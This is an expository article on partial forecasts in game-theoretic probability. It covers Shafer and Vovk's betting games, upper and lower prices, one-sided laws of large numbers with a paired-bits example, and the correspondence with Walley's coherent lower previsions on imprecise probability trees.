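# Partial prediction in game-theoretic probability, defensive forecasting and incomplete models

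## What is a partial forecast?

A partial forecast gives probabilities for some features of what will happen and leaves the rest open. A doctor may know well how often a drug causes a rash but have no idea how many patients will come to the clinic tomorrow. The standard mathematics of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov formulated in 1933, starts from a probability measure, a function that assigns a number to every event under consideration. Game-theoretic probability, as Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk (2001) present it in the *Introduction* to *Probability and Finance*, starts instead from whatever bets somebody offers, and those bets may cover very little.

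### Tickets, prices and capital

A ticket is a promise to pay an amount, called its payoff, that depends on what happens. The simplest ticket pays 1 if some event happens and 0 if it does not, and its price is the event's probability. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3 is setting a price of 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. A ticket could also pay one unit for every millimetre of rain, and its price would then be the expected value of the rainfall in millimetres.

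The idea goes back to 1654 and a puzzle that Blaise Pascal discussed with Pierre de Fermat. Shafer's (2008) lecture slides, *What is risk?*, give a version with numbers. Peter and Paul are playing for $100 and have to stop when Peter needs one more point and Paul needs two. How much should Paul get? Pascal considered it fair for Paul to pay any amount to get back double if he wins the next point. If Paul won that point, the players would be tied and his position would be worth $50. So his position now is worth $25, the fair price of a ticket that pays $50 if he wins the next point and nothing if he loses it. Pascal thus derived a price for the whole game from prices for single points.

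People have disagreed about what such a price means. According to Shafer, Abraham de Moivre took it to be the value of the ticket but did not explain "value". Bruno de Finetti, who founded much of the modern subjective theory, took it to be the price at which *you* would buy or sell the ticket. Shafer himself takes it as a claim about the world, which anyone can test by betting against it: no strategy for buying and selling at these prices will multiply the money it risks by a large factor.

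The test is a game with three players. In each round, Forecaster sets prices, Skeptic decides what to buy or sell at those prices, and Reality then decides the outcome. All three see each other's moves. *Betting interpretations of probability* (Shafer, 2010) lists several things that could fill these roles. Forecaster might be quantum mechanics, a market or a television weather forecaster, and Skeptic might be an investor or a scientist testing a theory. Reality is whatever happens. When Skeptic is a scientist, his money is imaginary and his bets do not change what is possible in the world.

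Skeptic's money is his capital. It starts at 1 and may never fall below 0. Suppose the price of a ticket on some event is p and Skeptic buys s tickets. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Then

new capital = old capital + s × (y − p).

A negative s means that Skeptic sells tickets, collecting p for each now and owing 1 for each if the event happens. With a capital of 1 and a price of 0.3, he can buy at most 3.33 tickets, because he would lose all his capital on a dry day. He can sell at most 1.43, because he would lose 0.7 on each if it rained.

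Because Skeptic's capital can't fall below 0, we have good reason to doubt the prices if he turns 1 into 1,000. Without this floor, he could raise his stake after every loss and come out ahead as soon as one bet succeeded, so his winnings would not be evidence about the prices.

### Complete and partial forecasts

A forecast is complete when it specifies a probability measure. As Shafer and Vovk put it, choosing a probability measure means recommending a definite price for every payoff that one can define, a price at which one might either buy or sell. Even for ten bits, a complete forecast requires 1,023 separate numbers, because there are 1,024 possible sequences and their probabilities add up to 1.

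Forecaster can fall short of this in two ways. She may offer no ticket on some payoff, or she may offer only a one-sided price, at which Skeptic can buy but not sell, or sell but not buy. For example, a bookmaker who sells a ticket on a horse for 0.25 and refuses to buy it back at that price has committed himself to the view that the horse's chance is no better than about one in four, but not to how much worse it is. Shafer and Vovk allow both kinds of gap and let them vary, so Skeptic may get bets on every aspect of the next outcome in some rounds and none in others. The few prices he does get still limit what other payoffs can cost, because he can combine bets to get upper and lower prices for those payoffs.

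One-sided prices have not always been accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, de Finetti in effect assumed that anyone who will not buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. If he was right, everyone has a single number for every event, and we can find it by raising the price until the person switches from buying to selling. But someone asked to bet on whether a stranger's cat is more than six years old may sensibly refuse both to buy and to sell at 0.4.

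In 1951 Robert Fortet proposed a betting game that allows this refusal, and Shafer describes the game in his 2010 slides. For each number x, Forecaster chooses between paying x for a ticket on the event and paying 1 − x for a ticket against it, or says that he cannot choose. Suppose he bets on the event whenever x is below 0.2, bets against it whenever x is above 0.6, and cannot choose in between. Then 0.2 is his lower probability for the event and 0.6 is his upper probability. Cedric Smith questioned de Finetti's assumption in 1961, and thirty years later Peter Walley developed a full theory from that criticism.

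The gap between the two numbers is a natural measure of how partial a forecast is. Gert de Cooman and Filip Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise probability trees*, describe the two extremes. If the gap is zero for every payoff, each payoff has a single fair price and the forecast is complete. The vacuous forecast, which commits Forecaster to nothing, has the widest possible gap, with lower probability 0 and upper probability 1 for every undecided event.

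Some forecasts that look complete are partial. For example, a weather forecaster might announce a probability of rain every evening, at which Skeptic may either buy or sell. This two-sided price is a complete forecast for each day's rain. But a probability measure for the whole year would also have to contain the numbers she would have announced in November if October had been dry, and she never worked those out. Shafer and Vovk emphasize this case. They argue that because her forecasts draw on maps, experience and perhaps a computer program that keeps changing, it makes no sense to treat them as conditional probabilities from a distribution that somebody wrote down at the outset.

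### Why stop short?

The simplest reason for a forecast to be partial is that a theory may give no probabilities for some events. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for the result of a measurement once a scientist has decided what to measure, but none for the scientist's decision. Shafer and Vovk think such gaps are normal in science, which in their words "describes only islands of order in an unruly universe". They would like a theory of probability that leaves the same gaps.

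Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) gives a reason based on computation. Many learning methods have guarantees that hold only if one of the forecaster's models is the true description of the environment. Running all these models takes more computation than running any one of them, so the guarantees cover only environments simpler than the forecaster. Most real environments are not that simple, but even a very complex one may have some simple features, and Kosoy wants the forecaster to capture those however the rest behaves.

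The evidence may also be too thin for a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the probability that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 would have trouble explaining why the answer is not 0.75001. Defenders of precise probability reply that people fall short of exact numbers only because they lack computing power and insight into their own minds. Their opponents think that even a perfect reasoner should sometimes have no exact number, because the evidence does not support one. The dispute is about what a rational belief is, so better computers would not settle it.

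Economists know a similar distinction from Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases where we do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Later writers call the second kind Knightian uncertainty.

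A forecast that mixes the two can be written as a set of measures, a collection of probability distributions none of which we single out as the right one. The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 1961, which holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. In every distribution, blue and yellow add up to exactly 2/3, which the ranges alone don't show. A ticket that pays on "blue or yellow" therefore has an exact price, even though neither colour has one. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee in which each member holds a complete opinion and the forecast is what the committee as a whole believes.

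### The paired-bits example

Suppose bits arrive in pairs. Forecaster offers no bets on the first bit of a pair. After Reality announces it, Forecaster offers a mismatch ticket, which pays 1 if the second bit differs from the first. Skeptic may buy as many of these tickets as he can afford at 0.1 each, but he may not sell any. An example is a telegraph line that sends every bit twice, where an engineer may have a good idea how often the two copies disagree but no idea what people will choose to send. Kosoy's paper has a stricter version, in which the second bit always copies the first.

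If Skeptic buys s tickets, his capital changes by s × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9s after a mismatch and by −0.1s after a match. His capital must not fall below 0, so s can be at most ten times his current capital. Suppose he always sets s equal to his current capital, spending a tenth of it on each pair. A mismatch then multiplies his capital by 1.9 and a match by 0.9. If the pairs come out 00, 10 and 11, his capital goes from 1 to 0.9, then to 1.71, then to about 1.54.

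Three pairs are too few to prove anything. But if 30 of the first 100 pairs are mismatches, the same strategy turns 1 into more than 140,000, and few people would still believe in the price of 0.1. If there are no mismatches, Skeptic can do no better than not betting, and the forecast is not discredited. By offering the ticket at 0.1, Forecaster claims that at most about one pair in ten is a mismatch, and she leaves open whether mismatches are much rarer.

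In the two-sided variant, Skeptic may also sell the mismatch ticket at 0.05, collecting 0.05 for each ticket and owing 1 for each if the bits differ. If he always sells as many tickets as he has units of capital, each match multiplies his capital by 1.05, and a mismatch cuts it to a twentieth. After 100 matches in a row he has about 131 times his starting capital. So a run of perfect copies, which was harmless to the one-sided forecast, counts heavily against this one. Forecaster is now claiming that mismatches are neither much more common than one in ten nor much rarer than one in twenty. The selling price has to be the lower of the two, because if Skeptic could buy at 0.05 and sell at 0.1, he could do both at once and gain 0.05 whatever happened. Shafer and Vovk call a game coherent when it gives him no such certain profit.

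Neither version of the forecast constrains the first bits, which could all be 0 or could alternate. Before a pair begins, we also cannot give a useful probability for its second bit, since that bit mostly follows the first. Once the first bit is 1, however, we can say that the second will be 1 with probability at least 0.9. The forecast describes how the two bits are related, which we can know without knowing either bit.

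This partial forecast can be described as a set of probability measures. A complete forecast of one pair takes three numbers: the probability q that the first bit is 1, the probability of a mismatch after a 0, and the probability of a mismatch after a 1. In both versions q can be anything from 0 to 1. Each mismatch probability can be anything from 0 to 0.1 in the one-sided version, and from 0.05 to 0.1 in the two-sided version. Within these limits, all three numbers may change from pair to pair and depend on the earlier bits in any way.

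If we filled the gap by pricing the first bits at 0.5 to express ignorance, Skeptic could bet against that price. If the first bits happened to be 1 twenty times in a row, a Skeptic who staked everything on 1 each time would multiply the starting capital by more than a million. The forecast as a whole would then have failed badly, even if the price for mismatches was exactly right. Leaving the first bits out avoids this, but it gives no help to anyone who has to act on a first bit. Many classical theorems of probability still hold in a generalized form when few payoffs have prices, according to *Game-theoretic probability*, a short introduction from CIMAT, a Mexican mathematics institute.

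Three traditions have developed tools for such forecasts. Shafer and Vovk treat the price of 0.1 as an offer and judge it by whether Skeptic can grow rich from it without risking bankruptcy. Walley treats the price as a fact about a person, that she would sell the mismatch ticket for that much, and asks which other bets she must accept to be consistent. Kosoy treats the limit on mismatches as an "incomplete model", a hypothesis about an infinite sequence, and looks for a forecaster whose predictions will come to agree with every true hypothesis on a given list.

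## How do prices for a few quantities bound the price of everything else?

In the paired-bits example Forecaster sells only the mismatch ticket. Someone who wants a different payoff, such as 1 if the next two pairs are both mismatches, can build it out of mismatch tickets, and the cost of building it is an upper limit on what the payoff is worth. Shafer and Vovk call this pricing by dynamic hedging. The term comes from finance, where an investor hedges a commitment by trading so that he can meet it whatever happens. The hedge is dynamic if he adjusts his holdings along the way.

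### The rules of the game

Skeptic's capital starts at K₀ = 1. In each round n = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Forecaster announces which bets she offers and at what prices.
2. Skeptic chooses any combination of these bets.
3. Reality announces the outcome yₙ.
4. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + his net gain from the round.

He must choose his bets so that Kₙ stays at 0 or above whatever Reality announces.

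*How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) starts with a simple game. Forecaster announces a number m between 0 and 1, Skeptic buys M tickets that cost m each and pay y, and Reality picks a y between 0 and 1. Skeptic's capital changes by M × (y − m). For example, y could be the share of the sky that clouds cover at noon. Forecaster prices that share but not, say, the event that the sky is completely clear. In the paired-bits example, each pair is one round, and M cannot be negative because Skeptic can only buy.

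When the offers take a more general form, Shafer and colleagues put a few conditions on them. Skeptic may take any fraction or multiple of a bet, add bets together and throw money away. If he can make every bet in a rising series, he can also make the bet that the series approaches, which matters for proofs about infinitely many rounds. Every bet must also have at least one outcome at which he gains nothing, which makes the game coherent. Finance has a similar no-arbitrage principle, but according to Zheng (2004) its standard version relies on probabilities, while coherence depends only on the rules of the game.

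### What a hedge costs

Let X be any payoff that depends on the course of the game. Its upper price U(X) is the least starting capital from which Skeptic can be sure to end with X or more:

U(X) = inf { a : some strategy turns a into at least X, whatever happens }.

The symbol "inf" stands for a minimum that Skeptic may only be able to approach, so he might need a tiny amount more than U(X). In a game that never ends, his capital has to reach X in the limit. The lower price is

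L(X) = −U(−X).

If Skeptic already owns a ticket that will pay X, the lower price L(X) is the most he can spend today and be sure that the ticket, together with suitable bets, will cover it. Shafer and Vovk also call the upper price the cost of X and the lower price its scrap value.

Their example is a share that costs $8 today and will cost either $5 or $10 tomorrow, and a ticket that pays $100 if the share goes up and nothing if it goes down. An investor with $60 can borrow $100 without interest and buy 20 shares. If the price falls, he loses $3 on each share and has nothing left after repaying the loan. If it rises, he gains $2 on each and has $100. These payoffs are the same as the ticket's, so its upper and lower prices are both $60.

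If the share may also stay at $8, the ticket no longer has an exact price. The upper price is still $60, because the investor has to cover the other two cases. But the lower price drops to $0, because if the share price doesn't change, the ticket is worthless and any shares he holds gain nothing.

An extra chance to trade before the close can narrow the range to a single price again. Suppose the share moves to $7 or $9 by noon tomorrow, from $7 it closes at $5 or $8, and from $9 it closes at $8 or $10. The investor starts with $25 and buys 25 shares. At $7 he has lost everything and sells. At $9 he has $50 and doubles his holding to 50 shares, which gives him $100 if the share closes at $10 and nothing if it closes at $8. The three possible closing prices are the same as before, but the ticket now has an exact price of $25. Shafer and Vovk warn that the example is misleadingly simple compared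 with real markets, where prices can move in many ways between trades.

Coherence implies that the lower price L(X) is at most the upper price U(X). One hedge starts from U(X) and ends with at least X, and another starts from U(−X) and ends with at least −X. If Skeptic runs both, he starts with U(X) + U(−X) and ends with at least 0. The starting sum can't be negative, because he would then have a certain gain, which coherence rules out. So U(X) ≥ −U(−X) = L(X).

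Several other properties follow in much the same way:

- Monotonicity: if X never pays more than Y, then U(X) ≤ U(Y), because every hedge for Y also covers X.
- Constants and multiples: U(X + c) = U(X) + c for any constant c, and U(cX) = c × U(X) if c is not negative.
- Subadditivity: U(X + Y) ≤ U(X) + U(Y), because Skeptic can run the two hedges side by side. A combined hedge may be cheaper. For lower prices the inequality points the other way.
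- Iteration: the upper price of X today equals the upper price today of whatever X will cost after the next round. So one can start from the last round and work backwards, as Pascal did.
- Complements: the lower probability of an event is 1 minus the upper probability that it fails to happen.

Another offer from Forecaster can only lower upper prices, raise lower prices or leave them unchanged, because Skeptic is free to ignore it. If the upper and lower prices of X are equal, their common value behaves like the expected value in ordinary probability. If the same is true of Y, the price of X + Y is the sum of the prices of X and Y.

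The rule against negative capital doesn't make a payoff more expensive to hedge if the payoff is never negative. If Skeptic's capital ever fell below 0, Reality could choose outcomes that gave him no further gain, and he would finish below 0 and fail to cover the payoff. So any successful hedge already satisfies the rule. This is why an upper probability can also measure evidence. When an event has upper probability 0.001, Skeptic can risk 0.001 and end with 1 if the event happens, multiplying his capital by a thousand.

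Upper prices can also be described using supermartingales. A process assigns a number to every situation, meaning every possible history of the game so far. It is a supermartingale if Skeptic, holding the current number as his capital, can always find a bet that leaves him with at least the next number. U(X) is the lowest starting value of a supermartingale that ends at or above X. In the paired-bits example, the process that is multiplied by 1.9 after each mismatch and by 0.9 after each match is a supermartingale. A process that is multiplied by 1.05 after each match and by 0.05 after each mismatch is not a supermartingale if Skeptic can only buy, but it is one if he can also sell at 0.05.

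In their 2001 book, Shafer and Vovk work mostly with capital processes, which they call martingales when Skeptic can take either side of every bet. They rebuilt the theory in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019), where the chapter *Abstract Testing Protocols* develops what they call "upper expected values", together with supermartingales, for a broad class of games.

### Prices in the paired-bits example

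Suppose a payoff will be worth h after a mismatch and l after a match. What does Skeptic need before the second bit? With capital K and s tickets at 0.1, he must satisfy

K + 0.9s ≥ h and K − 0.1s ≥ l.

If h > l, he buys h − l tickets and needs K = 0.1h + 0.9l. No smaller K is enough, because adding a tenth of the first inequality to nine tenths of the second gives K ≥ 0.1h + 0.9l for any s. If l > h, he buys no tickets, because they lose money in the case where he needs more, so he has to start with l.

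Consider the ticket that pays 1 if the next two pairs are both mismatches. After one mismatch, Skeptic needs 0.1 to buy a whole ticket on the second pair, which pays 1 if that pair is also a mismatch. After a match he needs nothing. So he starts with 0.01 and buys a tenth of a ticket on the first pair, which pays him 0.1 if that pair is a mismatch. The upper probability of two mismatches is therefore 0.01.

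To end with 1 if there is at least one mismatch, he needs 1 after a mismatch on the first pair and 0.1 after a match. He starts with 0.19 and buys 0.9 of a ticket on the first pair for 0.09. A mismatch brings him to 0.19 + 0.81 = 1, where he stops. A match leaves him with 0.10, which buys one ticket on the second pair. So the upper probability of at least one mismatch is 0.19.

Two independent events of probability 0.1 would give these values, but we have not assumed independence. The value 0.01 depends only on Forecaster selling the second ticket at 0.1 whatever happened in the first pair.

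The events "at least one mismatch" and "two mismatches" both have lower probability 0. Every ticket Skeptic could buy loses money on a match, so he would have to start with 1 to be sure of having 1 if no mismatch occurs. "No mismatch" therefore has upper probability 1, and "at least one mismatch" has lower probability 1 − 1 = 0. Two mismatches imply at least one, so their lower probability can't be higher.

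The table gives the prices before the first pair begins, for the original game and for the variant in which Skeptic may also sell the ticket at 0.05.

| Event | Buying only: lower, upper | Buying at 0.1 and selling at 0.05: lower, upper |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches in two pairs | 0, 0.01 | 0.0025, 0.01 |
| At least one mismatch | 0, 0.19 | 0.0975, 0.19 |
| Exactly one mismatch | 0, 0.19 | 0.0925, 0.185 |
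| The first bit is 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In the original game, "exactly one" costs as much as "at least one". After a first mismatch, Skeptic must hold 1 in case the second pair is a match, because he cannot bet on a match. Hedging "exactly one" and "two" separately costs 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.20, but a single hedge covering both costs only 0.19. This strict subadditivity never occurs when every payoff has an exact price.

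The probability that the first bit is 1 has the widest possible range, from 0 to 1. Skeptic can't bet until Reality has announced the bit, so he still has only his starting capital at that point. To be sure of having 1 if the bit is 1, he must start with 1, and selling mismatch tickets doesn't change this. The upper probability of a 1 is therefore 1. The same argument applies to a first bit of 0, so the lower probability of a 1 is 0. Combinations that include the first bit can still have useful bounds. For example, "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0" has an upper probability of 0.1, although the first bit alone has no price.

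### A law of large numbers from one price per round

A single price per round is enough to prove the law of large numbers. Suppose that every outcome y lies between −1 and 1, and that before each outcome Forecaster offers a ticket that pays y for a price of 0. Skeptic may buy or sell the ticket. Forecaster offers no bets on y², on whether y will be positive, or on how one outcome relates to another.

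There are N rounds, and S is the sum of the outcomes so far. Skeptic starts with capital 1 and buys 2S/N tickets in each round, so he sells when S is negative. He is betting that the sum will move further from 0.

His gain in a round is 2Sy/N. Because (S + y)² = S² + 2Sy + y², we can write the gain as

2Sy/N = [(S + y)² − S²]/N − y²/N.

The term in square brackets is the amount by which the squared sum grows in this round. Adding up the first n rounds gives

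Kₙ = 1 + Sₙ²/N − (y₁² + … + yₙ²)/N.

Each square is at most 1 and there are at most N of them, so the last term subtracts at most 1. Hence Kₙ ≥ Sₙ²/N, so Skeptic's capital never falls below 0 and is at least S²/N after N rounds.

Now suppose the average outcome S/N ends up at a distance of e or more from 0. Then S² is at least N²e², and Skeptic has at least Ne². If he scales all his bets down and starts with 1/(Ne²), he ends with at least 1 in this event. So

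upper probability that the average is e or more away from 0 ≤ 1/(Ne²).

With N = 10,000 and e = 0.05, the average can be 0.05 or more away from 0 only if the sum is at least 500 or at most −500, and Skeptic then ends with at least 500²/10,000 = 25 times his starting capital. The upper probability of this event is therefore at most 1/25 = 0.04, so the average stays within 0.05 of 0 with lower probability at least 0.96.

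Textbooks derive the same bound from Chebyshev's inequality for uncorrelated variables whose variance is at most 1, but here the outcomes need not be random. Reality sees every bet before she moves and may try to ruin Skeptic. She can succeed only by bringing the average back to 0, for instance by alternating between 1 and −1, which leaves him with nothing after an even number of rounds.

In *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, Shafer (2008) applies the same result to measurements. An instrument gives readings of an unknown quantity and is never off by more than C, and the price of each reading is the true value. With at least KC²/e² readings, Skeptic can multiply his capital by K unless the average reading is within e of the truth. For a thermometer that is never more than 2 degrees off, an accuracy of 0.1 degrees and K = 20, 8,000 readings are enough.

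A strategy that reinvests its gains does much better. Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, let Skeptic buy εK tickets in each round, where ε is a fixed fraction and K his current capital. His capital is then the product of the factors 1 + εy. Since ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² whenever t ≥ −1/2, after n rounds

ln K ≥ εS − ε²n.

In the example with 10,000 rounds, setting ε = 0.025 turns a starting capital of 1 into at least e^6.25, about 518, if the average is 0.05 or more. To guard against averages below −0.05 as well, Skeptic can put half his money into the mirror-image strategy and be sure of about 259 in either case.

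The same inequality leads to the strong law of large numbers, which concerns a game that goes on forever. Shafer and Vovk define an event as happening almost surely if Skeptic has a strategy that never risks bankruptcy and makes him infinitely rich should the event fail. They show that the average converges to 0 almost surely, in these steps:

1. If Skeptic's capital never exceeds some amount C, then S/n ≤ ε + ln C/(εn). The last term shrinks to 0, so in the long run the average can't stay above ε by any fixed margin.
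2. He divides his money among infinitely many accounts that bet on positive outcomes with ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and as many that bet on negative ones. Reality can keep every account bounded only by making the average converge to 0.
3. An account could grow large again and again and each time lose its gains. So he splits each one further and stops betting with each part once it has reached a set target.

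The proof doesn't depend on where the prices come from. If Forecaster announces a new price m in every round, Skeptic can use the differences y − m in place of y, and the average difference converges to 0. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on elections. Suppose that before every American presidential election, forever, these markets price a contract that pays $1 if the Democrat wins. Ignoring trading costs, either a trader can become infinitely rich without ever risking more than $1, or the average price approaches the share of elections that Democrats win.

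### One-sided prices give half of the law

If Skeptic can buy tickets but not sell them, he instead buys 2T/N tickets in each round, where T is S when S is positive and 0 otherwise. T² grows by at most 2Ty + y² in a round, so the earlier argument still shows that he ends with at least T²/N. The upper probability that the average is e or more is therefore again at most 1/(Ne²).

Nothing similar holds for low averages. If Reality announces −1 in every round, every ticket loses money and Skeptic does best not to bet. So the event that the average is −1 has upper probability 1. Shafer and Vovk draw the same conclusion for the infinite game: if Skeptic can only buy, the average difference between outcomes and prices will almost surely not stay above 0 in the long run, but it may fall below. If he can only sell, it will almost surely not stay below 0.

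The gain on a mismatch ticket is 0.9 or −0.1, which lies between −1 and 1, so the bound applies directly to the paired bits. For 10,000 pairs, the upper probability that at least 15 per cent are mismatches is at most 0.04. If Skeptic can also sell at 0.05, the other half of the law applies at that price, and in the long run the share of mismatches will almost surely settle into the band from 5 to 10 per cent. The share may keep moving within that band, because the prices do not force it to converge.

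### What the other classical theorems need

In all of these theorems, Skeptic can achieve something against any opponents. The theorems therefore still hold if we restrict the opponents, for example by making Forecaster take her prices from a probability measure. Shafer and Vovk use this to recover the standard limit theorems as special cases of the game-theoretic ones. An ordinary probability measure would give Skeptic many more bets than the one he used above, but the proof shows that he doesn't need them.

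But the price of y alone is consistent with outcomes that are always 0 and with outcomes that are always 1 or −1. The payoff S²/N measures how far the sum is from 0. The strategy above hedges it from a capital of 1, and no smaller capital is enough. Its lower price is 0, since Reality can keep the sum at 0 throughout. Theorems about the size of fluctuations therefore need more than a price for y.

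Even the law of large numbers needs more if outcomes have no limits. As Shafer and Vovk explain in *Kolmogorov's Law of Large Numbers*, a chapter of the 2019 book, Reality could then answer any bet, however small, with an outcome so extreme that it bankrupts Skeptic. The remedy is a second ticket, which pays the squared difference (y − m)² and has a price v, a game-theoretic version of the variance. Skeptic's gain becomes

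M(y − m) + V((y − m)² − v),

where V is the number of squared tickets he buys. For extreme outcomes the square outweighs any loss on the first term, so he can bet again.

To see this in the finite proof, take m = 0 and suppose that v is never more than 1. Skeptic buys 2S/N ordinary tickets as before, and also 1/N of a squared ticket. His gain in a round is then [(S + y)² − S² − v]/N, and again he ends with at least S²/N. The price of the square replaces the earlier limit on y. Because he never sells squared tickets, he needs only a price at which he can buy them, which amounts to an upper bound on the variance.

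For the infinite game, the chapter summaries in Shafer and Vovk's *Probability and Finance* (2001) give a condition that goes back to Kolmogorov. The average difference converges to 0 almost surely if the sum of vₙ/n² over all rounds is finite, which allows a constant variance price vₙ but not one that grows in proportion to n. This condition can't be weakened, because when the sum is infinite, Reality can prevent convergence without making Skeptic infinitely rich. Miyabe and Takemura (2011), in *Convergence of random series and the rate of convergence*, replace the square with payoffs that grow more slowly, so in standard terms the outcomes need not have a finite variance.

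The law of the iterated logarithm describes the largest fluctuations. Let A be the sum of the variance prices so far. In the standard theory, the running sum of y − m keeps coming back close to the curve √(2A ln ln A) but eventually stops exceeding it by any fixed proportion. When A is 10,000 the curve stands at about 211. Miyabe and Takemura (2012), in *The law of the iterated logarithm in game-theoretic probability*, set out what Shafer and Vovk needed in 2001 for each part of this:

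- That the sum eventually stays below the curve, up to any fixed proportion, requires a price for y and a one-sided price for its squared deviation. A must also grow without limit, and single deviations must remain small compared with √(A/ln ln A).
- That the sum keeps returning to the curve requires a squared ticket that Skeptic can sell as well as buy. Forecaster must also announce in advance how far the next outcome can be from its price, and these ranges must remain small in the same sense.

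The difference arises because a one-sided variance price allows Reality to make every outcome equal to its price. Skeptic then gains nothing from any squared tickets, and the sum never moves. Miyabe and Takemura found that Forecaster does not need to announce the range if she instead prices a third ticket whose payoff grows slightly faster than the square, such as |y − m|^2.5.

Under the central limit theorem, the sum of many small fluctuations approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The theorem also has a one-sided version, in which Forecaster gives only an upper bound on the variance. With exact variance prices, Skeptic can hedge a payoff that depends on the final sum at nearly the price that the normal distribution gives. With only an upper bound, the price can be higher. For example, if the variance is exactly 1 in each of N rounds, the normal distribution gives a probability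 of about 0.023 that the final sum S is at least 2√N. If the variance is only bounded by 1, Reality can let the sum fluctuate until it reaches 2√N and then hold it there by making every later outcome 0. A fair random walk is about twice as likely to reach a level at some time as to finish above it, so the upper probability is close to 0.046.

A version of Lévy's zero-one law holds whatever prices Forecaster offers. In the ordinary law, the probability of an event, given what we have seen so far, tends to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it doesn't. Shafer and colleagues prove a version for upper prices: as the game goes on, the upper price of a bounded payoff almost surely does not stay below its eventual value. If an event happens, its upper probability therefore almost surely approaches 1, however few bets Forecaster has offered. An event that doesn't happen may keep an upper probability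 of 1 forever, because with few prices Skeptic may have no way to bet against it.

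## How do betting prices match coherent lower previsions on a probability tree?

In Shafer and Vovk's theory, Skeptic can hedge at any prices, whatever Forecaster's reasons for offering them. In the theory Walley set out in his 1991 book, the prices express a person's beliefs. Shafer and Vovk drew on gambling systems and martingales, while Walley followed Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Peter Williams, who had looked for a rational model of a person's betting. In 2008 de Cooman and Hermans proved that the two approaches give the same numbers in any game with a fixed maximum length.

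### The gambles a person accepts

In Walley's theory, a gamble is a payoff that may be negative, and accepting a gamble means agreeing to receive its payoff once the outcome is known. If Forecaster sells a mismatch ticket for 0.1, she accepts a gamble that pays her 0.1 after a match and −0.9 after a mismatch, which we write as (0.1, −0.9).

Walley calls the set of all gambles that a person accepts coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

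1. Avoiding partial loss: she never accepts a gamble that can lose but cannot gain.
2. Accepting partial gain: she accepts every gamble that cannot lose.
3. Combination: if she accepts two gambles, she also accepts their sum.
4. Scaling: if she accepts a gamble, she also accepts any non-negative multiple of it.

Combination and scaling would be unreasonable for sums of money, because someone may be willing to risk $1 but not $1 million at the same odds. Walley therefore measures payoffs in units of utility, each worth the same to the bettor however many she already has.

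Under the axioms, accepting a few bets commits Forecaster to accepting many others. Write (a, b) for the gamble that pays her a if there is no mismatch and b if there is. If she only sells the mismatch ticket at 0.1, the smallest coherent set consists of all gambles with a ≥ 0 and 9a + b ≥ 0, so she must accept (1, −9) but need not accept (1, −10). If she also buys the ticket at 0.05, she accepts (−0.05, 0.95) as well, and the set grows to all gambles with 9a + b ≥ 0 and 19a + b ≥ 0. These are the gambles that do not lose on average, whether the probability of a mismatch is 0.1 or 0.05.

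The lower prevision of a payoff f is the highest price at which she would buy it:

lower prevision of f = sup { α : she accepts f − α }.

"Sup" stands for a maximum that she may only be able to approach. The upper prevision is the lowest price at which she would sell f, and it equals minus the lower prevision of −f. In the two-sided game, buying the mismatch ticket at α means accepting (−α, 1 − α), which satisfies both conditions when α is at most 0.05. The ticket's lower prevision is therefore 0.05, and the same reasoning gives an upper prevision of 0.1. Someone with a vacuous forecast accepts only gambles on which they cannot lose.

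### From local beliefs to prices for the whole tree

In an event tree, each node represents a history so far, and the branches from it represent Reality's possible next moves. An imprecise probability tree adds a coherent set of gambles at every node where Reality still has a move, and these gambles depend only on that move.

For two pairs of bits, the tree has 15 such nodes. At five of them, Reality is about to announce the first bit of a pair, and Forecaster accepts only gambles that cannot lose. At the other ten, Reality has announced the first bit of a pair but not the second, and Forecaster accepts the gambles that follow from her prices for the mismatch ticket. If every node had an exact probability for each branch, this would be an ordinary probability tree. Christiaan Huygens seems to have been the first to draw one, in the seventeenth century.

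Forecaster fills in the whole tree at the start. A gamble at a later node is one that she accepts now, on the understanding that both sides call it off if Reality never gets there. Which gambles on the complete course of events does this commit her to? Walley's answer is natural extension, which adds every gamble that coherence forces on her and no others:

1. She turns each gamble at a node into a gamble on the whole tree, which pays nothing on any path that misses the node.
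2. She chooses one accepted gamble at every node and adds them all up. She must accept this total, which on each path is the sum of her results along the way.
3. She must also accept any gamble that is at least as good as such a total, because the difference between them cannot lose.

De Cooman and Hermans prove in their Marginal Extension Theorem, which generalizes a result of Walley's, that the resulting set is already coherent, so Forecaster can stop here. The main step is to show that any total that can lose can also gain. Suppose a total includes a gamble that can lose at some node, and go to the first such node on a path. Because the local set there avoids partial loss, Reality has a move at which Forecaster gains. At every later node Reality can choose a move at which Forecaster does not lose, so after a limited number of moves the path ends with a positive total.

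The lower prevision of a payoff f on the whole tree is the largest α for which f − α is at least as large as one of these totals on every path. A choice of one gamble per node is also a strategy for Skeptic, who takes the other side of each gamble and gains whatever Forecaster loses. So f − α is at least Forecaster's total on every path exactly when f plus Skeptic's gains is at least α on every path, and the largest such α is the lower price from the previous section.

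By de Cooman and Hermans's Matching Theorem, every tree of local beliefs with a limit on the number of moves has a matching coherent betting game, and every coherent betting game of limited length has a matching tree. Each payoff's lower price in the game equals its lower prevision in the tree, both at the start and at every later node where Reality still has a move.

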